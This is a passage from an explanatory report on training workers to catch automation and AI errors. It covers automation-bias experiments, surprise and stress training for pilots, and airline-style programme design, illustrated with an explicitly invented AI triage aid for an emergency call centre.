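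Bahner and colleagues view this narrowness favourably. The students had evidence that the alarm was unreliable but none that the diagnoses were, so they adjusted their trust only in the alarm, as a well-calibrated user should. That is reasonable, but it means that a trainer cannot rely on one vivid failure to make people careful in general. For example, an AI scribe can omit symptoms as well as invent them. A doctor who has practised only with invented symptoms has learned to question what is in the note, but may not think to check for omissions.

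In Manzey and colleagues' experiment with an early wrong diagnosis, all the students had also been told always to cross-check the aid, so the benefit of the early failure came on top of a warning. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier conference paper on the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that the two errors among students who had seen the early failure both came from the 22 who worked through twenty correct diagnoses in between, rather than the 22 who worked through five. Two people are too few to establish that the protection was fading, and the research has not followed anyone over a period of months.

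### A better explanation

The Berlin experiments compared practice with a rather thin warning. A fuller explanation may do more, as Skitka found in a second study for NASA. It used the same flight simulation as the study in which students followed two thirds of an aid's wrong instructions. This time 144 students took part, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs, and they received one of three kinds of instruction:

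| What students heard in training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's directions against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check every direction | 3.31 |
| They must check, because people rely too much on such aids and make two particular kinds of error, which they can prevent | 2.59 |

Students who learned about the two errors made about a third fewer commission errors than students given the ordinary instructions, and significantly fewer than students told only to verify. The instruction to verify did not help significantly by itself. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every direction from the aid, which had no effect.

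Pairs made as many errors as people working alone. The pilot flew and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. This is discouraging for managers who hope to make an AI system safe by having two people sign off its output, at least if the second person is busy with something else.

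None of these measures reduced omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, regardless of what they had been told in training. This may be because a wrong instruction reminds people of the lesson, whereas nothing appears on the screen when the aid misses an event. The evidence for practice is stronger for missed events, because practice cut failures at the first missed alarm in Berlin from 80% to 18%.

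*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* claims that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This result is consistent with that claim, because students given the best explanation still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. But the explanation took only a few minutes, and an employer would welcome the one-third reduction it achieved. The experiments did not directly compare a good explanation with failure practice, but there is no reason to choose between them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot course for second-year medical students that includes both a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot.

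### What the practice has to contain

Since practice with one kind of failure does not protect people against another, a trainer has to first list what the system does for the worker, then include a failure of each function in the training. For an AI tool that screens invoices, the exercises should include fraudulent invoices the tool misses, honest ones it flags, and fraudulent ones it flags for the wrong reason. An agent that writes code and reports on its own work can make mistakes in the code and in the report.

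The trainee also has to find out that the failure happened. The Berlin experimenters ensured this with the written record and the feedback after each period, and results from AI assistants suggest that it matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who received no feedback were less readily persuaded by an assistant's false claims than others were by true ones, so they noticed the falsehoods to some extent. Yet at the end they trusted that assistant as much as other people trusted a helpful one. The paper suggests that they were sure enough to keep their own opinion but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. A seeded error that a trainee quietly corrects may therefore teach her little unless someone confirms that she was right.

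Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also improved after feedback, fixing more of an AI agent's hidden defects once they had seen how their earlier solutions had performed. This experiment comes closest to testing failure practice with a current AI tool, but it had no group that received only a warning, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from encountering the failures.

Practice must also deal with people who look at the evidence without taking it in, as some of the Berlin students did. If a trainer only asks whether they checked, they will truthfully say yes. It would be better to have trainees say what the reading or source document shows before they accept the aid's answer. For example, a pharmacist would read out the allergy in the patient's record, and a contract reviewer would read out the notice period. This remedy is a guess based on how the errors arose,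 and it needs its own trial.

The failures should come while trainees have other work to do, because that is when people stop watching the system. They should also come at unpredictable moments, which matters for preparing trainees for surprise as well. Few failures are needed. Two missed alarms in an hour of practice were enough in one Berlin experiment, and a single wrong diagnosis was enough in another.

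### Does it make people reject good advice?

Trainees who have watched an aid fail might start to ignore it, and their employer would then get less out of a good system. The Berlin results are fairly reassuring about this. The early failure lowered students' trust and led them to check more, but according to Reichenbach and colleagues they did not take significantly longer to decide on each diagnosis. The second failure lowered their trust less than the first, as one would expect if they had already allowed for failures.

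In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), after people all but ignored an AI recommendation that contradicted something they were almost certain of, they changed their minds on the next task in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. After adjusting for differences between participants, between rounds and in what people had believed beforehand, the difference shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the original difference probably arose because people with strong opinions rarely follow advice anyway, rather than because they lost faith in the AI.

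Experts can be reluctant to change their judgments whether an AI system is right or wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They agreed less with the planted errors (an average score of 2.73) than with the correct outputs (3.85), but they changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases after a planted error and 17% after a correct output. Keeping their own rating was the right response to a bad suggestion, but if any of their own ratings needed correcting, the good suggestions did little to correct them.

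The errors a trainer chooses to show may affect what people conclude about the system as a whole. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate when it failed at an easy task than when it failed at a hard one. A trainer who picks absurd mistakes because they are memorable, such as a chatbot failing to count the letters in a word, could therefore leave people with too low an opinion of a tool that is excellent at their work. It is safer to show errors that the tool has really made on that work.

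Most of the output in a practice session should also be correct, and feedback should cover the right answers trainees rejected as well as the wrong ones they accepted. In Berlin the aid was right on eight of the ten practice faults. If half the output in a session is wrong, as in the puzzles and the doctors' trial, trainees can do well by distrusting everything, and they may take that habit back to a system that is wrong once in fifty times.

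## Can people be trained to handle stress and surprise?

The Berlin students who experienced missed alarms during practice knew that the aid might fail again. At work, failures are often unexpected, and the person handling them may also be frightened or short of time.

Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what they observe. Startle is a quick bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. One can happen without the other. A gauge that slowly drifts the wrong way can surprise an operator without startling them, and a loud bang can startle someone who knew it was coming.

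Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that startle and surprise do harm in different ways. Startle causes acute stress, which can impair thinking and the control of movement. Stress takes up working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about, and makes it harder to direct attention.

A surprised worker has to work out what is happening. People interpret events through what psychologists call a frame, a set of connected knowledge and expectations about their situation. A nurse who believes that the oxygen sensor on a patient's finger has come loose will read each low number as further proof of a bad connection and keep adjusting the clip. To realise that the patient is getting worse, she has to give up her explanation and find another, which takes effort, especially under stress.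 If she fails, she may stay confused or jump to another wrong explanation.

### When the emergency does not follow the script

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies regularly, so they are a good test of whether rehearsal is enough. Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and gave them emergencies as they had practised them in training. All 18 responded correctly, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies differently from the usual drills, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Geven's explanation was that people who always know what is coming never practise recognising it.

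The press release gives no count of the errors. An emergency that looks unfamiliar may also be harder in itself, even for someone expecting it. Landman and colleagues in the Netherlands add that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. Landman's team used the same event twice in its own experiment to separate surprise from difficulty.

Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from stalls and other upsets in a moving simulator. Each then faced the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without, in an order that varied between pilots. For the surprise stall, the researchers led pilots to believe that a new part of the session, on illusions of movement, had begun, and asked them to look down at a scale and rate how sick they felt. While they were looking away, a simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

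| Step in the recovery procedure | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic thrust early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed the nose down before correcting the roll | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down enough to clear the stall warning and avoid another | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help hold the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

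No pilot completed more of these steps when surprised, and 14 completed fewer. They took 4.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.0, though looking away would have delayed them in any case. All of them still recovered without losing a dramatic amount of height.

The pilots do not seem to have forgotten the steps out of fear. Their average rating of surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10, but their anxiety rating rose only from 3.3 to 4.1, a difference that could be due to chance, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in both versions. They did report being more startled. One said that he had a different "mental image" of what was coming and "had to switch". If the main difficulty is switching from one mental image to another, teaching people to stay calm will solve only part of the problem.

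Many of these pilots also missed steps when they knew the stall was coming, because the practice had been short. Landman and colleagues accept that thorough training might have helped pilots follow the procedure even when surprised.

### Practising the same failures in different ways

The Dutch researchers next tested whether unpredictable and varied practice would help. They recruited twenty airline pilots to fly a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type that most of them had flown only a little. All the pilots practised the same failures, but for ten of them the practice was predictable and for the other ten it was unpredictable and varied. Each pilot made 14 short runs in about half an hour of flying: six take-offs with an engine failure, four low passes over the runway with a rudder failure, and four low passes with an engine failure.

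| | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| What pilots knew before a new problem | What would fail and how to respond | Only that something would fail |
| Order of the runs | All the runs of one kind, then all of the next | A different kind after every two runs |
| Details of the failure | Mostly repeated | Timing changed from run to run, and often the side affected |
| Conditions on the low passes | Steady | Turbulence, changes of speed, and poor visibility half the time |

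After the first run of each pair, the researchers told the pilots in the varied group what had failed and how to deal with it. This training resembles a maths exercise sheet that mixes several types of problem, so that pupils have to work out which method applies instead of repeating the last one.

The main test combined faults that the pilots had practised separately. They took off from an unfamiliar airport with a short runway, trees beyond it and a crosswind. The right engine gradually lost more than half its power. The left engine's power dipped for three seconds, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots then had to land, which none of them had practised with these faults.

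A pilot could work out from the practice runs why landing was hard. When one engine is weaker, the stronger one turns the aircraft and tips it to one side. The pilot corrects this with the control surfaces, but they become less effective as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots, they can no longer hold it level against strong thrust from one engine. Adding power, a natural response to losing speed, then tips the aircraft further. The pilot therefore has to land faster than usual or come in steeply with little power.

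Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight pilots in the predictable group, four lost control and four came down somewhere else. At 80 knots, the predictable group averaged 56% of full power on the working engine, compared with 19% for the varied group. Three pilots in the predictable group reacted to a loss of control by adding power, which made it worse.

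The varied group was not significantly quicker to identify what had failed. Its pilots seem to have better understood what the failure would cause next, and they rated the events as less surprising and easier to understand. During practice, however, they had taken longer than the other group to identify the problems, so an instructor who judged the two methods by how smoothly the sessions went would have chosen the worse one.

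This is evidence of transfer, the use of trained skills in situations that differ from those practised, but the transfer was limited. In another test, the displayed airspeed began to fall steadily below the true speed just after take-off, a fault unrelated to anything in the practice. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the predictable group 136, a difference that could easily be chance. Varied practice therefore seems to have helped pilots apply what they learned about uneven thrust to new situations, but not to handle surprises in general. The benefit was similarly specific for the Berlin students, whose practice with missed alarms did not help them with wrong diagnoses.

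The experiment was small and brief. No pilot practised to full proficiency, and the test came almost straight after the practice, so the experiment didn't measure how pilots would do months later. By a standard calculation, results of nine out of ten and two out of ten are consistent with a true gap of about 27 to 86 percentage points. The assignment was not fully random, because the researchers moved three pilots into the predictable group to balance the groups' experience. Three pilots in the varied group lost control during practice, which may have been an instructive shock, but the result remained significant without them. The researchers also changed predictability and variety together, so we can't tell from this experiment which one caused the difference.

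### How far to let a failure run

A trainer who stages failures also has to decide how soon the trainee should step in. Some aviation instructors worry that pilots who deliberately fly on past a stall alarm during an exercise will learn to ignore it. Landman, Mol and colleagues tested this with 40 airline pilots in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* Half slowed the aircraft themselves, watched the stall develop through its successive warnings, and recovered at a set point. The others began each exercise with the simulator paused at that point and had to recover at once.

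In a surprise stall afterwards, both groups reacted in about two and a half seconds, so pilots who had flown past alarms did not respond noticeably later. Those pilots pushed the nose down less violently and were somewhat better at telling real stalls from false ones, although the latter difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also felt more pressed for time. Landman and colleagues conclude that watching a stall develop is good for pilots. The differences are small and mixed, so the safer conclusion is only that the feared harm did not appear. This evidence gives trainers no strong reason to stop every exercise at the first sign of trouble.

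### Practising under pressure

These experiments tried to prepare people for the unexpected. Stress exposure training deals more directly with the strain. It grew out of research for the US Navy, which began a large programme on decisions under stress after the cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking warplane in 1988 and shot it down. Psychologists in that programme adapted an older method called stress inoculation. Aronson, Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Brief Mental Skills Training on Emergency Medicine Residents’ Stress Response*, describe its three phases, which stress exposure training follows:

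1. People learn how acute stress affects performance.
2. They acquire and rehearse ways of coping with it, such as controlled breathing.
3. They apply these skills under stress, which in stress exposure training means practising the task itself while the pressure rises.

An emergency dispatcher might begin with a talk on how stress narrows attention, practice a short breathing exercise, and then handle simulated calls that become louder, faster and more distressing.

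The best summary of the evidence covers the third phase, mostly without the other phases. *Pressure Training for Performance Domains* (Low, Sandercock and colleagues, 2020) combined 14 studies with a total of 394 participants. In each study, one group practised a skill under simulated pressure and a comparison group did not, then both took a test under pressure. The groups that had practised under pressure did better by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. Excluding one study of police trainees with an exceptionally large effect reduced the average to 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.94, as reported in the body of the paper).

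If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.67 would put the average trained person ahead of about three quarters of the comparison group. In one golf experiment with an effect close to the larger average, people who had trained under pressure holed at least two and a half more putts out of 25 than the comparison groups. Those groups had practised as much, so the pressure seems to have made the difference.

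Training does not seem to make people less nervous. In experiments by Oudejans and Pijpers that Low and colleagues discuss, trained and untrained participants were both still anxious in the final test and both tried harder, but the extra effort improved results only for the trained participants. Darts players who had practised throwing under pressure kept up their performance in the test, while those who had experienced the pressure without practising got worse.

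The pressure came most often from having someone judge the performance, but also from rewards and forfeits. Such consequences appear to raise anxiety more than making the task harder does. An employer could arrange some of them cheaply, for instance by having a respected colleague watch and score an exercise.

It is unclear how much this helps office workers or nurses. Ten of the 14 studies were of sport, and the other four trained police in shooting. A golfer under pressure knows what she has to do and must do it well, whereas someone checking an AI summary has to work out what, if anything, is wrong. The studies also tested people on the skills they had practised, under the same kinds of pressure, and only one tested them again after a delay. The three studies with more than five sessions had a smaller average effect, 0.42, but their results varied so much that the true effect could be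 anything from a moderate harm to a very large benefit.

### Calming down in four steps

Another approach is to give people a short routine for the moment after a shock. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, designed one with the initials COOL:

- **Calm down:** take a deep breath, sit upright, and relax the shoulders and hands.
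- **Observe:** read out the basic instruments and say what the aircraft is doing, before trying to explain it.
- **Outline:** decide what makes sense and what does not, and form a diagnosis.
- **Lead:** make a plan and carry it out.

Twenty-four airline pilots heard a ten-minute briefing on startle and surprise. Twelve then spent ten more minutes learning the procedure and practised it in the simulator, while the others flew the same practice scenarios without it. All the pilots then flew four scenarios, each with a sudden problem such as a stuck wing flap or cargo that broke loose and slid towards the tail. The researchers scored each pilot against a list of criteria.

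| Average share of criteria met | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosis of the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

Pilots with the procedure made better decisions once the first danger had passed. More of them, for example, left extra distance for the final approach when their airspeed display was unreliable. But they were worse at keeping the aircraft under control in the first seconds. Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers had told these pilots that flying the aircraft came first, and all of them had agreed. Still, when the cargo slid back and forced the nose up, at least five began reading out their instruments before they had recovered. One took a deep breath and listed his readings while the aircraft was still stalling.

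Eagerness to try the new procedure in front of its inventors may explain some of this. Even so, Landman and colleagues suggest adding a first step that tells pilots to fly the aircraft. Similarly, a worker whose AI agent is deleting files would need to halt the agent before taking a deep breath.

The procedure did not help with diagnosis, which matters most when an aid gives false information. In the scenario with an unreliable airspeed display, half of each group reduced power within two minutes, which the researchers took as a sign that the pilot had identified the fault. In another scenario, a bird strike set off a false stall alarm. Eleven pilots in each group worked out that the alarm was false, and most had first lowered the nose as if it were real. Lowering the nose did little harm and gave them time to check whether the alarm was correct.

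The procedure also did not make pilots feel calmer. Those who used it reported slightly more anxiety and mental effort, although the differences could be due to chance. They still found it useful, typically rating it three or four out of five.

A larger European project reached a more favourable conclusion from weaker evidence. *Startle Effect Management* describes a technique that the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) developed with the airline KLM for Europe's aviation safety agency and tested on forty KLM pilots. A pilot first presses her back into the seat, breathes deeply, tenses and relaxes her muscles, and asks her colleague by name how he is. Both pilots then say what they see, hear, feel and smell. Finally, they look ahead and ask whether they are missing information, whether their sources conflict and whether their assumptions are right.

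After the training, pilots did better on behaviours such as collecting information after an unexpected event, and a classroom session with simulator practice worked better than a classroom session alone. However, Landman and colleagues object that the pilots' task was to carry out the technique properly, not to make the best decision. The technique tells pilots to call out what they observe, so a higher score for collecting information partly means that they did what they had just learned. The project therefore shows that airline pilots can learn such a routine quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that the routine makes flights safer.

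The course had to be short because NLR expected that anything over four hours would put off most airlines. It takes three hours, half of that in a simulator. NLR concluded that pilots would need more repetition to benefit over time, which would add to the cost.

### Breathing, self-talk and mindfulness

Mental skills training teaches people to manage their thoughts and bodies in any stressful situation, so one course could in principle serve many jobs. Results so far are mixed. Aronson and colleagues tested a short version on 61 junior emergency doctors in Chicago. The trained doctors had a 20-minute session on controlled breathing, positive self-talk, picturing success and using a cue word to focus. A month later, after a five-minute refresher, they treated a simulated patient in critical condition.

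The trained doctors' anxiety fell by 1.7 points on a scale from 20 to 80, while that of the untrained doctors rose by 0.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Measurements of their heartbeat showed no effect either. Yet 91% of the trained doctors called the topic very relevant to their work, compared with 26% of the others, so an employer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have considered the course a success.

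The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers wanted 36 doctors in each group but had only 25 in the trained one. They also let 23 doctors join the untrained group on the day of the test, which undermined the random assignment. More importantly, they did not compare how well the two groups treated the patient. Pressure training seems able to improve performance without reducing anxiety, so a trial that measures only stress may miss the benefit employers care about.

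A much longer programme had some effect on performance. In *The Benefit of Mental Skills Training on Performance and Stress Response*, Jensen, Bernards and colleagues (2020) followed 203 US Marines through a punishing 12-week reconnaissance course. They randomly assigned each platoon to mental skills lessons drawn from sports psychology, to mindfulness lessons, or to the usual course. The lessons ran from weeks 3 to 10.

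During a mock ambush, the most stressful part of the course, Marines who had either kind of lesson were better than the others at recalling a map reference they had seen earlier, and they plotted it faster. Those who had the sports-psychology lessons also plotted it more accurately. But both groups did worse than the others on a communications test (averaging 88 and 86 out of 100, against 92). Jensen and colleagues had expected the lessons to help on this test and could not explain the lower scores. Patrol scores did not differ reliably between the groups.

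Because the researchers assigned whole platoons, any other difference between those platoons could account for the gains or losses. The instructors also differed, since a retired Marine who had passed the same course taught the sports-psychology lessons and an outsider with less experience of the Marine Corps taught mindfulness. The results give some reason to think that weeks of lessons can help people think under extreme stress, but Marines short of food and sleep face very different conditions from workers in a claims office, and few employers could spare workers for that long.

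### Does it work with AI systems?

None of these training experiments involved an AI assistant or agent. The nearest evidence is the pathology study in which time pressure made people move further towards an AI system's advice, but that study didn't train anyone to resist the pressure. Some of the pilots had to cope with misleading automated aids, such as the false stall alarm, but those aids gave a single signal that a pilot could compare with other instruments, which is simpler than judging a page of plausible text.

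Varied practice seems the method most likely to carry over from aviation to work with AI systems, because its benefit appears to come from understanding how a problem works rather than from anything specific to aircraft. Staff who use an AI tool to screen invoices, for example, would practise on duplicate bills, altered bank details and wrongly flagged suppliers in mixed order, without being told which comes next. In predictable practice, they would be told in advance that they would spend an hour on duplicates.

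Calming routines have a narrower use, because a person has to notice that something has happened before she can begin one. An outage or an agent that starts sending messages to customers would prompt her, but a fluent summary with a missing clause would not, since it causes neither surprise nor startle. For silent errors, it may make more sense to have workers ask the KLM pilots' three questions, about missing information, conflicting sources and assumptions, at a fixed moment such as the point of approval, though this is also untested.

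A first trial would be fairly cheap, since it needs no flight simulator. An employer could train two groups of staff on AI outputs containing the same planted errors. One group would be told about the errors in advance and see them sorted by type, while the other would see them mixed together without warning. A month later, both groups would check a new batch of outputs to a deadline, including a kind of error neither had seen before. The employer would count the wrong outputs each group accepted and the right ones it rejected.

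## How is a training programme designed?

An employer who wants to use failure practice, mixed scenarios and rehearsal under pressure still has to decide how much of each to include, and in what order. Nuclear plants do this by a method called the systematic approach to training, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines by five elements:

1. Analyse the job.
2. Derive learning objectives from the analysis, stating what people should be able to do afterwards.
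3. Design and deliver the training around those objectives.
4. Check during training whether trainees have mastered them.
5. Revise the training according to how people then perform at work.

*Training Effectiveness and Innovation*, from Royal NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre that developed the KLM startle technique, describes a similar sequence. A general off-the-shelf AI course usually lacks the first and last steps, because the seller has not studied the buyer's jobs and does not see what happens in them after the training.

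To illustrate each step, this section uses the example of an American emergency call centre that is about to introduce an AI triage aid. The aid listens to each call, suggests the incident type and priority, fills in the address, and raises an alert if the caller's situation changes. The call-taker makes the final decision. The aid and all the figures for its training programme are invented, but the facts about ordinary call-taker training come from *PACE* by Chen, Zhang and Ma (2026), who worked with the emergency centre in Nashville, Tennessee.

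### Analyse the task twice

The designer first describes the job as people do it without the aid. Chen and colleagues worked with call-takers and training officers to map the call-taker's job as 1,053 linked items covering 63 types of incident. The items were questions to ask, instructions to give, and conditions that determine which questions and instructions follow.

The links matter because one weak skill can cause many calls to fail. Chen and colleagues generated 500 artificial calls from the centre's manual, which has 857 points for an assessor to check, and removed one skill at a time. On average, removing a skill made 11% of the checkpoints impossible to meet and 49% of the calls fail. For example, establishing whether a patient is conscious affects what the call-taker does next in cases of cardiac arrest, choking, drowning and overdose.

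The designer then goes through the same list with the aid switched on and marks who now does each item. If the aid prompts the question about consciousness, call-takers will no longer have to remember it, but they will need it badly in an outage. This second analysis also identifies new tasks, such as comparing the address on the screen with what the caller said. The programme has to cover both the skills the aid takes over and the new tasks it creates.

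### List the failures and rank them

The supplier's records and a trial on recorded calls will reveal some of the aid's failures, and its future users can find others. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes involving users while the system is still being trained. Wood writes mainly about military AI and compares its operators to the handlers of combat dogs, because a handler and dog have to get to know each other before the dog will obey. Future operators would likewise study the data an AI system learns from, watch the mistakes it makes and try to trick or break it. After the system entered service, they would help to diagnose its faults and have a say in retraining it.

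Wood sketches this approach but does not test it in an experiment. The weakest part is the expectation that familiarity will give handlers reliable "gut feelings" about when a system is about to err. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many hidden defects programmers fixed. Most employers also buy a finished model, which the supplier may replace with one that behaves differently. Still, a call centre could let a few call-takers spend a day trying to break the aid before it goes live. This would cost little and probably reveal failures that the designer had missed.

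The list of adverse conditions will soon be too long to practise in full. Airlines had the same problem. According to the *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (2013) from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, training rules were based on accidents in early jets, and regulators kept adding events until refresher courses were full and had become a box-ticking exercise. The industry developed evidence-based training in response.

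To decide what deserved time in the simulator, experienced pilots scored each threat or error from 1 to 5 on three scales. Likelihood is how often a pilot will have to intervene. Severity is the most likely result, rather than the worst possible one, if the pilot has had no training for the event. Training benefit is how far training would reduce the harm. An item stayed on the list if it passed any of these tests:

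- The product of all three scores was above the median for the list, and training benefit was at least 3.
- Likelihood multiplied by severity was above the median.
- Training benefit was at least 4.

The table applies the method to the triage aid. ICAO gives its top likelihood score to anything that happens more than once a year, which is too coarse for someone who takes dozens of calls in a shift, so the table's scale runs from once in a career (1) to every shift (5).

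| What the aid does | Likelihood | Severity | Training benefit | Product | Main competency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a change in the caller's situation | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 | Noticing what is unreported |
| Sets the priority too low | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 | Accepting or overriding |
| Enters the wrong address | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 | Checking independently |
| Goes down completely | 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 | Unaided work and fallback |
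| Sets the priority too high | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 | Accepting or overriding |
| Carries a detail over from the previous call | 1 | 5 | 4 | 20 | Checking independently |
| Responds a few seconds late | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Managing workload |

The first three failures pass the first test. The outage and the carried-over detail qualify only under the third test, which covers rare events that people handle badly without training. A priority that is too high fails all three tests, but the designer should still include it, because trainees who saw only priorities that were too low might learn to raise every one.

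These scores are opinions, and multiplying them makes the result look more precise than it is. ICAO's working group checked its pilots' judgements against observations of about 10,000 flights, recorder data from more than 3 million, and over 3,000 accidents and incidents. A new AI tool has no such history, so the call centre should score the list again after a few months of use.

### Write the scenarios

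Airlines put many of these events into line-oriented scenarios, in which a full crew flies a realistic flight in real time and problems come up during ordinary work. A call centre can do the same by hiding the aid's errors among routine calls.

No crew can practise every malfunction, so ICAO sorts the demanding ones into five groups by what they require of the crew. The groups cover malfunctions that need immediate action, need complicated procedures, make the aircraft hard to control, deprive the crew of instruments, or have consequences that the crew must manage for a long time, such as a fuel leak. A crew that handles one malfunction well gets credit for the rest of its group.

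EASA's non-binding *Oversight guidance for the transition to EBT Implementation (Baseline)* (2025) recommends at least five malfunctions a year, one from each group. A crew needs seven, because each pilot should take a turn at the controls for a control problem and for an instrument problem. Some airlines also score each malfunction from 1 to 5 on all five characteristics, then cap the total for any one malfunction in the part of the session that assesses pilots. Some also limit the combined score of all the malfunctions in a session, which can stop an instructor from accidentally making the session impossible by including several hard ones.

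Grouping failures this way saves a lot of time, but it assumes that skill in handling one failure carries over to others in the same group. The Berlin students who practised with missed alarms did no better with wrong diagnoses, so groups for AI failures should at least separate cases where the AI gives no warning from cases where it gives wrong advice. Two failures with the same technical cause may belong in different groups if the worker must respond to them differently.

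Scenarios should also come from the workplace. For example, EASA says an airline whose safety reports show collision alerts over Spain should set its collision scenario in Spanish airspace. Our call centre would use two similarly named streets in its own county. EASA also advises airlines to test every lesson plan before using it, to check that the timings work and the simulator can do what the lesson needs.

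### Choose how realistic to make it

In Royal NLR's approach, people learn parts of a task with simple equipment and practise the whole task in a realistic setting. Call-takers can practise comparing addresses on a printed sheet, but a drill on losing the aid halfway through a call needs a desk, a headset and a caller who keeps talking.

An organisation can also move from simple to realistic exercises in stages. *Operationalising resilience for disaster medicine practitioners* describes a programme for land-based and air- and sea-based rescue organisations. The programme began with a table-top exercise, in which participants talked through a shared scenario and discovered weaknesses in how they worked together. The organisers used these weaknesses to plan a more realistic exercise with open-ended problems. Resolving the basic confusions first kept them from getting in the way later.

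A hospital preparing for computer downtime could use the same order. Staff from a ward, the pharmacy and the laboratory would first talk through how they would work for four hours without electronic records. They might find that the paper drug chart has no space for allergies, or that nobody knows who decides when to go back to the computers. After fixing those problems, they would rehearse on a simulated ward with the screens off, and finish by entering the paper records into the system. This last step is easy to forget, and if a nurse gave a dose during the outage and never entered it, a colleague could give it again. This example is adapted from disaster medicine and does not show that downtime exercises reduce errors.

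Simulation has practical advantages even when it is only modestly realistic. *Simulation training in radiation oncology* points out that staff can repeat an exercise at any time without disrupting the clinic, and that tutors don't have to look after patients while they teach.

### Brief, practise and debrief

An evidence-based module for pilots has three phases. The instructor first watches the crew handle a realistic flight to find out what training they need. The crew then practises demanding manoeuvres. In the third and longest phase, they work through scenarios that develop their competencies. One Chinese airline, whose pilots took part in the fatigue study *ASFT-Transformer*, divides a six-hour session into an hour of briefing, two hours of scenarios, two hours of manoeuvres, and an hour of evaluation and debriefing.

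ICAO thinks older programmes spent too much time on checking, and that pilots learn better once the test is over. It also wants instructors to find out why something went wrong instead of asking the pilot to repeat the manoeuvre. If a call-taker sends an ambulance to the wrong address, for example, she may not have looked at the address, may have looked without taking it in, or may have noticed that it conflicted with what the caller said and believed the AI aid anyway. Her trainer could not find out which of these happened by having her repeat the call, but might by asking her what the caller had said.

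Good debriefing is a skill in its own right. EASA recommends 21 to 24 hours of preparation for instructors, including an assessment of their own competence. Halldale's *EBT Review Reveals What Really Works in Pilot Training* (2025) reports a talk by Michael Varney, whose company Salient reviews such programmes for airlines. Varney says many instructors still go into debriefings without having decided what the pilots should learn. He also sees airlines drift back towards their old methods within two or three years.

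### Do the airline programmes work?

Varney reports that the share of pilots failing their checks at one airline fell from 3.4% to 0.4% as soon as evidence-based training began, and that runway safety incidents at another fell by 65–70% within three years.

The first figure is weak evidence of better flying, because pilots are unlikely to have become eight times less likely to fail overnight, whereas a new way of assessing them could change the failure rate at once. One of Varney's customers told him that the airline must be doing something wrong because nobody was failing any more. The runway figure is more persuasive because instructors do not grade those incidents. But Varney, who sells services for this kind of training, chose that airline from about 90 clients, and there is no comparison with airlines that kept the old method. Dubois reports in *Daily Memo* that experts are only beginning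 to measure the benefits in operations.

The main reason to copy the airlines is therefore that their design process is sensible. Individual parts of the process are better supported by evidence than the process as a whole, particularly the varied practice that the Dutch researchers tested.

### Research on people and AI together

Researchers have barely begun to test courses that train people to work with AI as a team. In 2021 the US National Academies listed what such research needed, and estimated that training to calibrate people's expectations of autonomous teammates was six to ten years away. The American company Sonalysts then began designing a testbed, a simulated task on which researchers could compare training methods.

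In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) surveyed 12 military experts from their own company about what a testbed for training such teams should contain. The experts wanted to measure whether team members sent useful information to the right person in time, which would also be sensible to measure in a call centre. They disagreed about whether people should see feedback on their performance as they worked, and four of the 12 opposed it.

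For a companion report, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) surveyed researchers in the field, 11 of whom answered at least some of the questions. Several said that suitable open-source testbeds already existed. In response, the company compared the alternatives in its third report, *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023). The fifth, by Asiala and McCarthy (2024), reviews ways of measuring personality, emotional intelligence and team cohesion. These reports are groundwork and do not provide a tested method of training.

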